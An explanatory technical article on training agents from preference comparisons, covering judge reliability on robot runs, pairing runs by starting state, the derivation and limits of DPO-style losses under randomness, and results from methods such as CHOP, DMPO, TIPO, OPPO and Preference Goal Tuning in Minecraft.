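Robot runs are hard to label for a different reason, since success can depend on a few pixels. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 judges on 2,197 attempts from 14 sources. It scored them by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes accepted and the share of failures rejected. Guessing scores 0.5 on this measure, and the best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 0.77. Judges did well when the outcome was visible in how an object moved and poorly when it depended on contact. On assembly tasks, none scored above 0.60.

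Navasardyan's team also read some of the reasoning behind one model's errors. The reasoning often mentioned what the model was unsure about, but the model still labelled the run a success. *OSCAR*'s judge tended to make the opposite error and missed a third of the successes, so a developer can't assume which way a judge will err.

Training a judge specially for robots doesn't reliably help. All five specialised judges in *FailBench* scored below the general models they were built from, though two were only slightly worse. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) reports a balanced accuracy of 95.2% for its judge on new runs by the same type of robot. On robots and laboratories absent from the training data, the judge ranked a random success above a random failure 89% of the time, compared with 90% for the model it was built from. A high published score is therefore weak evidence that a judge will work well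 with a new robot or camera. It is safer to have people label a sample of the agent's own runs and measure the judge on those.

Adding more judges helps little, because they tend to fail on the same runs. In both *OSReward* and *FailBench*, a majority vote of three strong judges beat the best single judge by only one or two points. For training data, another option is to discard doubtful runs. To train a cheaper judge, Sun's team kept only the runs on which several strong judges agreed, about 85% of the total. This removes random errors but keeps those that all the judges share.

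### Why runs should start from the same place

Correctly labelled trajectories can still make poor training data if they are badly paired. Preference Goal Tuning pairs good trajectories with bad ones at random, without matching their starting points. An agent that starts in a forest may gather ten logs clumsily, while one that starts in a desert searches sensibly and finds two. If the forest trajectory is preferred, training reinforces the clumsy gathering and discourages the sensible search.

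The effect can be large. Suppose the starting place shifts the number of logs by a standard deviation of 3, and the agent's behaviour shifts it by a standard deviation of 1. If the two are independent and normally distributed, the run with more logs is the better-behaved one in a share of unmatched pairs equal to

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{1}{\sqrt{1^2 + 3^2}} \approx 0.60.$$

If both runs start in the same place and nothing else varies, the share is 100%.

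When scene and behaviour are unrelated, these errors average out, though this takes more labels. But the two are often related. If an agent swims only where there is water, and watery places have few trees, swimming will look like a mistake no matter how many unmatched pairs are labelled.

The remedy is to run the agent at least twice from each start and compare only runs that share a start. A simulator can restore the same world and position exactly. With a real robot, someone has to put the objects back as closely as possible. Navasardyan's team did something similar when it built a sample for testing judges from one success and one failure in each of 50 sessions with matched scenes. If no reset is possible, a developer can at least compare runs from similar places, such as one forest run with another.

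A hundred runs can cover a hundred different starts, but only 50 if they are matched in pairs from the same start. Two runs from the same start may also be equally good and yield no label. For an agent that must work anywhere, two to four runs from each of many starts are probably better than dozens from each of a few.

### Best and worst runs

Using only the best and worst runs makes labels more reliable, because a judge seldom mistakes a run with no logs for one with twelve. But luck contributes more to extreme results than to ordinary ones. If luck accounts for half the variance in the number of logs (again assuming normal distributions), then when a run finishes ten logs above average, on average only five of those come from better behaviour. The other five come from luck, which won't recur.

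Selection does more harm when one behaviour is riskier than another. Suppose an agent can choose between two actions:

- The risky action yields 3 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1, so its mean is $0.9 \times 3 - 0.1 \times 20 = 0.7$.
- The safe action always yields 2.

The safe action is clearly better on average, but the risky action wins 90% of direct comparisons, since 3 beats 2. The Bradley–Terry model would score the risky action $\ln(0.9/0.1) \approx 2.2$ higher than the safe one.

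Choosing only the best and worst runs leads to the same mistake. With 500 runs of each action, about 450 of the risky runs yield 3 and the other 50 yield −20, while all 500 safe runs yield 2. The best 180 runs are therefore all risky, and the worst 180 consist of the 50 runs that yield −20 and 130 safe runs. Training favours the risky action because it appears in every winning run and only 28% of the losing ones. If the agent learns to take the risky action every time, its average falls from 1.35 per run to 0.7.

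Matching the trajectories' starting states doesn't help here, because chance affects the outcome after the agent chooses. The sample is representative, unlike the one in the gambling example from hindsight preference learning, so disasters occur at their true rate. But a ranking records only which run was worse, not by how much, so a loss of 22 counts no more than a gain of 1.

If the reward is available, the developer can weight each pair by the difference in reward. The risky action then scores 1 higher in 90% of pairs and 22 lower in the other 10%, an average difference of −1.3, which correctly favours the safe action. Human raters could instead compare batches of runs. A batch of ten risky runs beats ten safe ones only if it contains no disaster, which happens 35% of the time. Even a crude success check that accepts any run with a positive result would do better than the ranking, because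 it would accept every safe run but only 90% of the risky ones.

### How many comparisons are enough

Under strong assumptions, we can derive how the number of comparisons grows. *Dueling RL* (Pacchiano, Saha and Lee, 2021) considers a learner that repeatedly picks two policies, runs each once, and is told only which run was better. The paper assumes that the number of states is finite, that a run's score is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, and that labels follow the logistic rule of the Bradley–Terry model. The learner has to learn both the weights and how the environment responds to its actions.

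Their result limits the total shortfall, which is how far the chosen policies' expected scores fall below the best policy's, added up over all comparisons. (They call this regret, but it measures the cost of learning, unlike the regret of a segment.) After $T$ comparisons, the total is at most of the order of

$$\left(\sqrt{d} + H^2 + S\right)\sqrt{dT} + \sqrt{SATH},$$

leaving out logarithmic factors. Here $S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of actions and $H$ the number of steps in a run. Because the total grows with $\sqrt{T}$, the average shortfall per comparison shrinks with $1/\sqrt{T}$, and halving it takes four times as many comparisons.

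This is a worst-case guarantee, and it poorly predicts how many comparisons are needed in practice. For 100 states, 4 actions, 20 steps and 5 features, the formula gives about 1.5 million comparisons, ignoring constants, to bring the average shortfall down to one unit of score. Knox's team got near-optimal driving on a grid with 100 squares from about 180 answers, although in a different set-up. An agent that plays Minecraft from pixels faces so many states that the formula gives no useful figure.

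Xu and others (2020), as summarised by Pacchiano and colleagues, bound the number of comparisons needed to find a policy close to the best. Their analysis doesn't assume that the preferences come from a reward, but it does require them to be consistent. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must beat C at least as often as A beats B, and at least as often as B beats C.

The logistic assumption also matters for the risky action. It implies that raters make mistakes, and that they make fewer when the difference between two results is larger. They prefer a result of 3 to a result of 2 only 73% of the time, but almost never prefer −20 to 2. If the features record the disaster, a learner can in principle recover the magnitudes from these rates and choose the safe action. A program that ranks by reward makes no such mistakes, so a learner can't recover the magnitudes from its labels.

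Even with human raters, large differences are hard to measure, because raters pick the better run practically every time whether the gap is 10 or 22. In Pacchiano's analysis, the margin of error on the weights grows with the inverse slope of the logistic curve, which is 4 for equal runs, about 22 for a gap of 3, and about 22,000 for a gap of 10. Pairing a very good run with a very bad one therefore produces a reliable label but gives little information about how much worse the bad run was.

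## Turning preferences into a training objective

Once the pairs have labels, the developer needs an objective, a number that training can raise or lower by adjusting the agent. The developer can fit a reward model to the pairs and then train the agent to score well on it. Alternatively, a direct objective trains the agent on the pairs themselves, with a loss calculated from the agent's action probabilities. Both methods usually start from the Bradley–Terry model, but they handle randomness and long trajectories differently.

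### Fitting a reward model first

Christiano and colleagues taught their simulated robot its backflip with a reward model. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2025), in *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning*, trace the two-stage method to that work and to a 2014 paper on programming by feedback. In the first stage, a network with adjustable weights $\phi$ gives each step a score, and these scores add up to a total $R_\phi(\tau)$ for the run. Training adjusts the weights to make the observed labels as probable as possible, which means minimising the cross-entropy loss

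$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(R_\phi(\tau^+) - R_\phi(\tau^-)\big)\right], \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $\tau^+$ is the preferred run of a pair, $\tau^-$ is the other run, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs. If the network gives the preferred run a score of 2 and the other a score of 1, the loss for that pair is $-\ln 0.73 \approx 0.31$. If the scores are swapped, the loss is 1.31, and if they are equal, it is 0.693.

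In the second stage, the developer freezes the network and uses ordinary reinforcement learning to raise the agent's expected score. The agent can practise on far more runs than people could label, because the network scores each new one. Khorasani's team warns that any overfitting in the network carries over into the policy.

### CHOP: learning to keep clear of obstacles

*CHOP* (Seneviratne, An and colleagues, 2026) used a reward model to adapt three robot navigation policies, GNM, ViNT and OmniVLA. Each takes camera images and a goal and outputs a short path as a series of waypoints. For each of 187,920 images from recorded drives, the team prepared four possible paths: the one the robot had taken, two copies of that path, one rotated left and one rotated right, and one that followed an annotator's advice about which side to favour. Annotators compared all six pairs for each image, which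 gave more than 1.1 million comparisons.

Both paths in a pair start from the same place because they share an image. But the robot had driven only one of the four paths, so the annotators had to guess from lines on the image what would have happened on the other three.

The reward model takes the image and a path and gives the whole path one score. On new recordings, it ranked 83% of pairs the way the annotators had. Two annotators labelled each image independently and agreed 79.3% of the time, so a better network might not have done much better.

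The team then used the same labels in two ways. For imitation, they took the path that won the most comparisons for each image and trained the policy to reproduce it. For reward tuning, they froze the reward model and minimised

$$-R_\phi(I, \tau_\theta) + \beta \cdot \frac{1}{2K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \lVert p_k - p_k^{\text{ref}} \rVert^2,$$

leaving out a constant. Here $I$ is the image, $\tau_\theta$ is the policy's path with waypoints $p_1, \dots, p_K$, and $p_k^{\text{ref}}$ are the waypoints the original policy would have chosen. Training can calculate from the frozen network which way to move each waypoint to raise the score, so it needs no trial and error. The second term is the penalty for leaving the original path. These policies output a path rather than action probabilities, so squared distance takes the place of KL divergence.

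The baseline in the table is the same policy trained on the recorded paths. A near-collision is a predicted path that passes within one robot's width of an obstacle. The last two rows come from 135 runs with a four-legged robot, 45 for each kind of training.

| | Recorded path | Imitating the preferred path | Reward tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-collisions, GNM | 5,529 | 2,219 | 2,156 |
| Near-collisions, ViNT | 5,192 | 3,848 | 3,497 |
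| Near-collisions, OmniVLA | 2,453 | 897 | 845 |
| Real runs that reached the goal (of 45) | 9 | 22 | 25 |
| Collisions and interventions in those runs | 43 | 24 | about 10 |

Averaged over the three policies, imitation cut near-collisions by 49.7% and reward tuning cut them by 53.1%, so most of the benefit came from the human labels, whichever method used them. Seneviratne and colleagues attribute the extra gain from reward tuning to its use of every comparison, while imitation uses only the preferred path. They may be right, but in the real runs reward tuning produced three more successes out of 45, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

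The drop in collisions from 24 to about 10 comes entirely from ViNT, which had 15 collisions after imitation and none after reward tuning. Even with reward tuning, ViNT reached the goal in only 4 of its 15 runs.

### Deriving the direct objective

If the policy gives each action a probability, as GROOT and language-model agents do, the developer does not need a reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced for language models in 2023, uses the policy's own probabilities as the score. Zhao and colleagues derive a version for whole trajectories. The steps below follow their derivation but replace their energy, which is low for good runs, with a score $R(\tau)$.

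Suppose we want the highest average score, minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference policy. If we could set the probability of every complete run freely, the best choice would be the target distribution

$$p^*(\tau) = \frac{1}{Z}\, p_{\text{ref}}(\tau)\, e^{R(\tau)/\beta}.$$

Each run's probability under the reference policy is multiplied by a factor that grows with its score, and the normaliser $Z$ makes the resulting probabilities add up to 1. If the reference policy produces only two runs, equally often, with scores of 1 and 0, the higher-scoring one gets a probability of 0.73 when $\beta = 1$ and 0.88 when $\beta = 0.5$.

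Solving this equation for the score gives

$$R(\tau) = \beta \log \frac{p^*(\tau)}{p_{\text{ref}}(\tau)} + \beta \log Z.$$

Apart from the constant $\beta \log Z$, a run's score is therefore $\beta$ times a log-likelihood ratio, which measures how much more likely the run is under the target policy than under the reference policy. Calculating $Z$ would require summing over every possible run, but the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two scores, so $\beta \log Z$ cancels.

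The probability of a run is the probability of its starting state, multiplied at each step by the policy's probability of the action and the environment's probability of the next state:

$$p(\tau) = p(s_0) \prod_{t} \pi(a_t \mid s_t, g)\, P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

The adapted and reference policies face the same environment. In the ratio, the starting state and the environment's probabilities cancel too, and only the actions remain. The predicted preference then depends on

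$$\Delta = \sum_t \log\frac{\pi(a_t^+ \mid s_t^+, g)}{\pi(a_t^+ \mid s_t^+, g_{\text{ref}})} - \sum_t \log\frac{\pi(a_t^- \mid s_t^-, g)}{\pi(a_t^- \mid s_t^-, g_{\text{ref}})},$$

and the loss for a pair is $-\log \sigma(\beta\Delta)$. In Preference Goal Tuning only the goal $g$ changes. When training changes the policy's weights instead, the formula keeps the same form.

### A pair of three steps

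The table shows the log-ratios for an imaginary pair after a little training. A value of 0.10 means the adapted agent is about 11% more likely than the reference to take that action.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred run | +0.10 | +0.20 | −0.05 | +0.25 |
| Other run | −0.15 | +0.05 | −0.15 | −0.25 |

The difference is $\Delta = 0.5$. Zhao's team used $\beta = 0.6$ in Minecraft, which gives $\beta\Delta = 0.3$ and a predicted probability of 0.574 that the preferred run wins. Before training, all the log-ratios are zero, so the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$. It has now fallen to $-\ln 0.574 \approx 0.554$.

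Only the sums affect the loss. The third action of the preferred run has become less likely and the second action of the other run more likely, but we can't tell from this pair whether those changes were mistakes.

### Why chance breaks the derivation

The derivation assumes that training can set the probability of a whole run, but part of what happens in a run may depend on luck. Take the earlier choice between a risky action, which yields 3 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1, and a safe action, which always yields 2. The reference policy takes each half the time, and $\beta = 1$. Before normalising, the target gives these weights:

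- Risky action, good result: $0.45 \times e^{3} \approx 9.04$
- Risky action, disaster: $0.05 \times e^{-20} \approx 0$
- Safe action: $0.5 \times e^{2} \approx 3.69$

So the target contains 71% risky runs that avoided disaster, 29% safe runs and almost no disasters. No policy can produce this mixture, because a tenth of all risky actions end in disaster and the agent can't change those odds.

Zhao and colleagues recognise that a frozen policy may not be able to reach the target, because its range of behaviour is limited. They propose looking for the goal whose runs come closest to the target, and they treat this search as equivalent to fitting the preference labels. In this example, the two give slightly different results. The closest policy by their measure takes the risky action 71% of the time, while the direct loss settles at 66% if raters follow the Bradley–Terry model.

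Both answers are far too high. The risky action scores 0.7 on average and the safe one 2, so the policy with the best trade-off between average score and KL divergence takes the risky action only 21% of the time. More labels won't fix this, because the target weights each run by $e^{R}$. That weight is already close to zero for a moderately bad run, so a disastrous run lowers the risky action's total weight barely more than a moderately bad one does.

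Reinforcement learning with a reward model avoids the error because it averages the score over the action's possible outcomes. But the reward model must learn that a disaster scores below −7, or the risky action will still look better, and comparisons give little information about gaps this large.

The starting state is random too. Zhao's derivation uses one $Z$ for all runs, so it cancels in every pair, but the resulting target also makes favorable starting states more common. If we derive the target separately for each starting state, each state has its own $Z$, which cancels only when both runs start in that state. This is another reason to compare runs from the same starting state.

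Khorasani's team points out that the existing theory of DPO covers only single decisions and deterministic environments. Even so, direct training can work well when outcomes are random. The team tested its own direct loss, which has no reference policy, on a grid where each move had a 40% chance of being reversed. Simulated raters who followed the Bradley–Terry model provided the labels. The agent learned faster and collected more reward than one trained through a reward model, even when the reward model's training used twice as many steps. Its performance came close to that of an agent trained on the true rewards. But every move carried the same risk of reversal, so the test did not include actions that usually turn out well but rarely lead to disaster.

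### What β does

Papers describe $\beta$ in ways that seem to conflict. In *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), it controls how far the agent may move from the reference policy. Zhao's team describes it as setting the strength of the preference signal.

A larger $\beta$ gives the agent a stronger push at the start of training but leaves it closer to the reference at the end. At the start, $\Delta = 0$ and each comparison gives a gradient of size $\beta/2$ with respect to $\Delta$. Now suppose raters prefer one kind of run to another 73% of the time. The loss is lowest when the predicted rate is also 73%, which requires $\beta\Delta = 1$. That means $\Delta \approx 1.7$ if $\beta = 0.6$, but $\Delta = 10$ if $\beta = 0.1$.

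This limit exists only because the raters sometimes disagree. If the same kind of run wins every time, as can happen when a program ranks runs by reward, the loss keeps falling as $\Delta$ grows, whatever the value of $\beta$. How far the agent moves then depends mostly on the learning rate and the length of training, so including a reference policy in the formula does not guarantee that the agent will stay close to it.

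Other losses do limit $\Delta$. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) uses the squared distance between $\Delta$ and a chosen value. Zhao's team shows that this approximates the direct loss near $\Delta = 0$ if the chosen value is $2/\beta$, or about 3.3 for $\beta = 0.6$. SLiC-HF stops increasing $\Delta$ once it is large enough. On six Minecraft tasks, the direct loss did best on four, and IPO and SLiC-HF on one each. The team didn't tune the losses separately for each task, so this is only weak evidence in favour of the direct loss.

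Developers mostly find the best $\beta$ by trial and error, and a value that works for one method is little guide to the right value for another. Zhao's team chose 0.6 after testing several values on wood collection with GROOT, then used it for all the Minecraft tasks, but they used 0.3 for a robot-arm policy. Khorasani and colleagues have a similar constant in their loss, and their agent learned almost nothing when it was 1 and did best when it was 0.001.

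### What happens in long runs

$\Delta$ is a sum over steps, so it grows with the length of the runs. Suppose that, after some training, the log-ratios average 0.05 higher per step in the preferred run than in the other, which corresponds to a change of about 5% in the probability of each action. Over 200 steps, the limit in Zhao's Minecraft tests, this gives $\Delta = 10$, and $\beta\Delta = 6$ when $\beta = 0.6$.

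The predicted probability that the preferred run wins is now 99.75%. The gradient is proportional to $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, which has fallen from 0.5 to 0.0025, a factor of 200. This pair therefore contributes almost nothing to further training, although the agent's individual choices have barely changed. Sometimes a 5% change per step is enough to change the outcome, but if success depends on a large change in one decision, the gradient may become too small before that decision changes enough.

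Wrong labels also become more harmful. If the label on such a pair is reversed, $\beta\Delta = -6$ and the factor is 0.9975, so the gradient with respect to $\Delta$ is about 400 times as large as for a correctly labelled pair.

A smaller $\beta$ helps, and with $\beta = 0.06$ the factor in the example is still 0.35. But a value that suits 200-step runs gives a very weak signal on 10-step runs, so some methods reweight the steps instead.

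### DMPO and runs of unequal length

Direct multi-turn preference optimisation (DMPO), by Shi and colleagues, handles pairs of runs that differ in length. In the derivation above, each run has a single normaliser, $Z$, which cancels even when the lengths differ. Shi's team instead starts from the rewards of single steps, so each step has its own normaliser.

In the usual step-by-step version, that normaliser depends on the current state, so it can't cancel between two runs that pass through different states. DMPO therefore changes the penalty. It compares how often two policies reach each combination of state and action, rather than how they act in each state. The normaliser is then the same constant at every step, but a 15-step run still contains five more copies than a 10-step run, ignoring discounting. To remove them, DMPO divides each run's discounted total by the sum of its discount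 factors, which turns totals into weighted averages. The resulting loss looks like the direct one, except that the log-ratio at step $t$ of a run with $T$ steps has the weight

$$\phi(t, T) = \gamma^t\, \frac{1 - \gamma^{T-t}}{1 - \gamma^T}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and ten steps, the first action has a weight of 1, the sixth 0.37 and the last 0.06. Early actions count most because they affect which states the agent reaches later.

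Discounting also solves the problem with long runs. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the weights of a 200-step run add up to about 10 instead of 200, so a gap of 0.05 per step gives $\beta\Delta = 0.3$ rather than 6. But the fiftieth action has less than 1% of the first action's weight, so a robot that carries a cup well for a long time and then drops it would learn almost nothing from the drop.

Comparing averages also changes the assumption about raters built into the loss. If the reward is −1 at each step until the agent reaches the goal, every run has an average reward of −1, however long it takes. The model then can't represent a rater's preference for the faster run.

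*SDPO* (2025), a study of conversational agents, criticises DMPO on related grounds, arguing that it counts the discount factor twice and divides by length without rigorous justification. It instead cuts segments of equal length from the two conversations, one of which contains a mistake, so that the normalisers cancel without any division. This fixes the algebra but brings back the difficulty of judging a segment without seeing what follows. Shi's team also acknowledges a limit of DMPO, accepting that no loss can optimise the intended objective exactly in every changing environment.

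### TIPO: weighting the steps that matter

Runs can also differ in length because people want the same task done differently. *Mobile GUI Agent Privacy Personalization with Trajectory Induced Preference Optimization* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that operate phone apps for two kinds of user: those who put privacy first and want the agent to, for example, refuse permissions or log out afterwards, and those who put convenience first. Annotators carried out 151 tasks both ways, producing 302 runs of about 27 steps each. Most steps in each pair of runs are unrelated to privacy.

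Their method, TIPO, first lines up the two runs step by step. Where one run has no matching step, a placeholder meaning "no action" fills the gap. The method then calculates a direct loss for each step, so there is no long sum to swallow the gradient, and makes two changes:

- Each step gets a weight between 0 and 1 according to how much the two actions differ in privacy. The weight multiplies the step's log-ratio difference, so in effect each step has its own $\beta$.
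- Steps where the preferred run has only a placeholder get a weight of zero, because training on them would teach the agent to output placeholders.

Training with the second rule can directly encourage the agent to add a protective step but not to leave one out, which is what the convenience-first user wants. Lin's team still found that the agent took fewer protective steps for such users than it did after DPO.

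| Training | Steps matching the reference run (%) | Compliance with the user's preference | Tasks where the two users got clearly different runs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 65.2 | 36.9 | 59.3 |
| DPO | 65.3 | 31.9 | 59.3 |
| TIPO without step weights | 65.3 | 35.5 | 59.3 |
| TIPO without the placeholder rule | 65.6 | 38.9 | 63.0 |
| TIPO | 65.6 | 46.2 | 66.7 |

Ordinary DPO led to lower compliance than imitation did, which supports Lin and colleagues' view that weighting all steps equally obscures the few important ones. The gain in the last column is less convincing. All its percentages are multiples of 1/27, so the test set probably had 27 tasks, and TIPO did better than DPO on two of them. The compliance score also counts protective and risky actions, which the weights emphasise, so it probably favours TIPO. Someone also has to write the rules for judging how private each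 action is. For a preference that is harder to put into rules, this could be as difficult as writing a reward.

### Contrastive preference learning

The methods so far score a run by what happened in it. Contrastive preference learning (Hejna et al., 2023) instead assumes that people judge segments by regret, meaning the quality of the decisions rather than the outcome. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (Cho, Ju et al., 2025) explains how the method turns this assumption into a loss.

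The starting point is a form of reinforcement learning that also rewards the agent for keeping its actions varied, with a weight $\alpha$. In this setting, the advantage of an action under the best policy $\pi^*$ is exactly

$$A^*(s, a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s).$$

The better an action is, the more often the best policy takes it. We can therefore replace the unknown advantages in the Bradley–Terry model with the log-probabilities of the policy in training, which gives

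$$-\log \sigma\Big(\alpha \sum_t \big[\log \pi(a_t^+ \mid s_t^+) - \lambda \log \pi(a_t^- \mid s_t^-)\big]\Big).$$

The loss needs neither a reward model nor a reference policy. With $\lambda = 1$, many policies fit the labels equally well, including some that favour actions absent from the data. Hejna's team therefore sets $\lambda$ below 1, which weakens the penalty on the actions in the less preferred segment. The segments must be the same length because each action's log-probability is zero or negative, so a longer segment would score lower just for containing more actions.

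This approach also handles chance correctly, provided the labels reflect regret, but the error returns if raters judge by results. In the example with the risky action, raters who judge the decision compare 0.7 with 2 and prefer the risky action in $\sigma(0.7 - 2) \approx 21\%$ of comparisons. With $\alpha = \lambda = 1$, the fitted policy takes it 21% of the time, the same as the best trade-off calculated earlier.

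### Correcting for who produced each run

Cho and colleagues argue that contrastive preference learning ignores which policy produced the runs being compared. It relies on the optimal advantage, which assumes that the best policy takes over after each action, although the runs may come from a weak policy. In their example, a weak policy gets its better result, 10, by going through one state, while the best policy gets 20 by going through another. If the learning method doesn't account for the two policies, the preferences give contradictory evidence about which state is better, and the method treats the contradiction as noise.

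Policy-labelled preference learning records which policy $\pi$ produced each segment and corrects the score of every action:

$$\alpha\Big(\log \pi^*(a \mid s) - \bar{D}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*; s, a)\Big).$$

The last term sums the expected KL divergence between the two policies over the steps after the action. In training, the policy being learned replaces $\pi^*$, and the loss moves it towards the policy that produced the preferred segment and away from the policy that produced the other. The method estimates the KL term from the rest of the same segment to avoid running the agent again from every step.

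The experiments used six simulated robot-arm tasks, with labels calculated from estimated regret instead of human answers. One dataset came from a single source, and the other mixed runs by policies that succeeded 20% and 50% of the time. The table gives the average success rate across the tasks. "Few labels" means one comparison per segment, and "many labels" means comparisons between all segments.

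| Training | Single source, many labels | Single source, few labels | Mixed, many labels | Mixed, few labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating preferred segments | 58 | 55 | 43 | 44 |
| Reward model, then reinforcement learning | 63 | 69 | 52 | 58 |
| Contrastive preference learning | 51 | 51 | 34 | 40 |
| Policy-labelled preference learning | 68 | 72 | 57 | 66 |

Using policy labels gave a large gain of 17 to 26 points over the contrastive method. The contrastive method did surprisingly badly, losing to plain imitation in every column even though the preference labels were designed to follow regret. Cho's team notes that its labels may be noisier than those in the original study, so the result may reflect noise as much as the missing policy labels.

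The lead over the reward model is less secure. It shrinks to between 1 and 5 points when the task of picking an object from a bin is excluded, and the reward model was better at the door-opening task on all four datasets. But the direct method has only about 6% as many parameters, because it has no separate networks for rewards and values.

When the policy that produced a segment is unknown, the method can treat the segment as coming from a policy that always takes the recorded actions. This reduced performance slightly on the single-source data but substantially on the mixed data. A developer adapting an agent seldom has this problem, since the runs come from the developer's own agent. Cho's team finds that its loss reduces to DPO when both runs of a pair come from the reference policy, as in Preference Goal Tuning. The correction therefore matters mainly when a developer reuses runs from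 earlier rounds or other agents.

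## Choosing what to change: the goal, part of the policy or all of it

A loss on preference pairs determines which runs training makes more likely, but the developer must still choose which of the agent's numbers to train. In GROOT, the Minecraft agent that takes a video as its goal, the policy has about 86 million weights, while the latent goal has 512 numbers. Training can adjust only the latent goal, add a small set of new weights to the policy, or change the whole policy. A few hundred labelled runs constrain 512 numbers much better than 86 million, so the choice affects how well an improvement carries over to new places and how much the agent's other behaviour changes.

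### OPPO: a best context learned from recordings

*Beyond Reward* (Kang, Shi and colleagues, 2023) used preferences to search for a goal vector before Preference Goal Tuning did. Its method, offline preference-guided policy optimisation (OPPO), learns from a fixed collection of recorded runs, some of them labelled with preferences in pairs, so the agent never acts during training.

An encoder compresses each run into a vector $z$, called its context. A policy $\pi(a \mid s, z)$ learns to reproduce the run from its context, much as GROOT learned to reproduce a clip from its latent goal. OPPO also trains one extra vector, $z^*$, as the best context. For a labelled pair with contexts $z^+$ (preferred) and $z^-$, it minimises

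$$\max\big(\lVert z^* - z^+ \rVert - \lVert z^* - z^- \rVert + m,\; 0\big).$$

This pulls $z^*$ towards the preferred run and pushes it away from the other. With a margin $m$ of 1, and distances of 2 to the preferred run and 2.5 to the other, the loss is 0.5. Once the preferred run is closer by at least the margin, the loss is zero and the pair has no further effect. The loss also adjusts the encoder, rearranging the contexts to fit the labels. After training, the agent acts with $z^*$ as its goal.

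Kang and colleagues tested OPPO on nine datasets from three simulated robots that hop, walk or run, with labels that a program derived from the true rewards. Scores were scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. Summed over the nine datasets, the policy scored 718 with $z^*$, 582 with the context of the best recorded run, and 449 with the context of the worst. The search therefore found a better goal than the best recorded run provided. This doesn't show that the agent outperformed its data, because the 582 measures the policy's imitation of the best run, not the run itself.

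OPPO also did about as well as a similar policy trained on the true rewards, which scored 715, and slightly better than one trained on a learned reward model, which scored 683. With labels from real people, OPPO scored 382 on four locomotion datasets and 355 on four robot-arm datasets, compared with 335 and 299 for a method that first fits a reward model. Cutting the number of labels from 50,000 to 500 lowered OPPO's total on the three hopping datasets from 283 to 251.

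Unlike OPPO, Preference Goal Tuning searches a goal space that preferences did not shape. Kang's team tested a similar setup with OPPO by using the preference labels to update $z^*$ but not the encoder, and the total score on three datasets fell from 200 to 184. Using a ready-made space can therefore lower performance somewhat, but it spares the developer from training a new policy.

### Training only the goal with Preference Goal Tuning

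Preference Goal Tuning (PGT) freezes the policy of an already trained agent and trains only its goal, a vector of 512 numbers. Zhao and colleagues first described it in 2024 and published a revised paper at ICML in 2026. For each task, PGT repeats the cycle described earlier for up to three rounds. In each round, the agent produces runs, and training uses pairs of good and bad ones. Training starts from the vector of the initial prompt, which also serves as the reference goal, and each step uses all the data.

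The main experiments used $\beta = 0.6$, with 180 good and 180 bad runs per task. This is more than the hundred or so that the team considers manageable for people to label.

PGT needs the frozen policy's weights during training to calculate how a slight change in each of the 512 numbers would affect each action's probability. A developer who can only send prompts to an agent therefore can't use it.

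The same vector feeds every step, so its gradient is a sum over all the steps in both runs. A change that makes chopping more likely beside one tree but wandering more likely everywhere else will usually make the policy worse overall. Training the policy's weights can give it a new response to that one tree, but training the vector can't.

The code that Zhao and colleagues released pairs two runs whenever one earned more than the other. It holds out some of these pairs and keeps the latent goal with the lowest loss on them. But the same run can appear in both a training pair and a held-out pair, so the held-out loss is a weaker check against overfitting than it looks. The example command also sets $\beta$ to 0.1 and collects only 50 runs, so using it as written does not repeat the paper's experiment.

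### What the method takes for granted

One of PGT's two assumptions about the frozen policy is that some latent goal makes it produce the behavior labeled as preferred, or something close to it. Where PGT improves performance on a task, a better goal than the initial one evidently existed.

The other assumption, which Zhao's team doesn't test, is that every latent goal produces sensible behaviour. Training can move the goal vector to a point that no real video would produce and that the policy was never trained on. In GROOT, points near a familiar goal should usually be safe, because the encoder and policy form a variational autoencoder, a kind of network trained to work from slightly noisy vectors. That argument doesn't cover distant points, and it doesn't apply to STEVE-1, whose policy takes its goal vectors from MineCLIP.

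A developer could check the assumption by moving a good latent goal in random directions, as far as training usually moves it, and watching the resulting runs. The result also matters for exploitation, because a policy that plays sensibly under every goal has fewer odd ways to earn a high score.

### Results on 17 Minecraft tasks

Zhao and colleagues tried PGT with GROOT and STEVE-1 on 17 tasks. They left out building tasks because the game gives no reward for them. For each task, they trained and tested in the same three scenes, with 1,000 test runs before tuning and 500 after. The table gives success rates for seven of the tasks.

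| Task | GROOT before (%) | GROOT after (%) | STEVE-1 before (%) | STEVE-1 after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting dirt | 27.0 | 62.8 | 16.3 | 36.4 |
| Making a crafting table | 5.4 | 14.6 | 4.0 | 9.6 |
| Using flint and steel | 1.2 | 7.4 | 73.6 | 76.6 |
| Collecting seagrass | 20.2 | 20.8 | 4.2 | 21.8 |
| Mining obsidian | 42.0 | 57.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Hunting | 31.2 | 39.8 | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| Combat | 31.7 | 36.6 | 0 | 0 |

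The headline figures are mean relative gains of 72.0% for GROOT and 81.6% for STEVE-1. A rise in success rate from 10% to 15% is a relative gain of 50%, so the mean is sensitive to tasks on which the agent started near zero. GROOT's rise from 1.2% to 7.4% with flint and steel counts as 517%, although the agent still fails more than nine times in ten. GROOT's median gain of 34.0% better describes a typical task.

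STEVE-1's mean gain covers only the 15 tasks on which it sometimes succeeded before tuning, and its median gain is 30.1%. It never succeeded on the other two tasks, combat and enchanting, before or after tuning.

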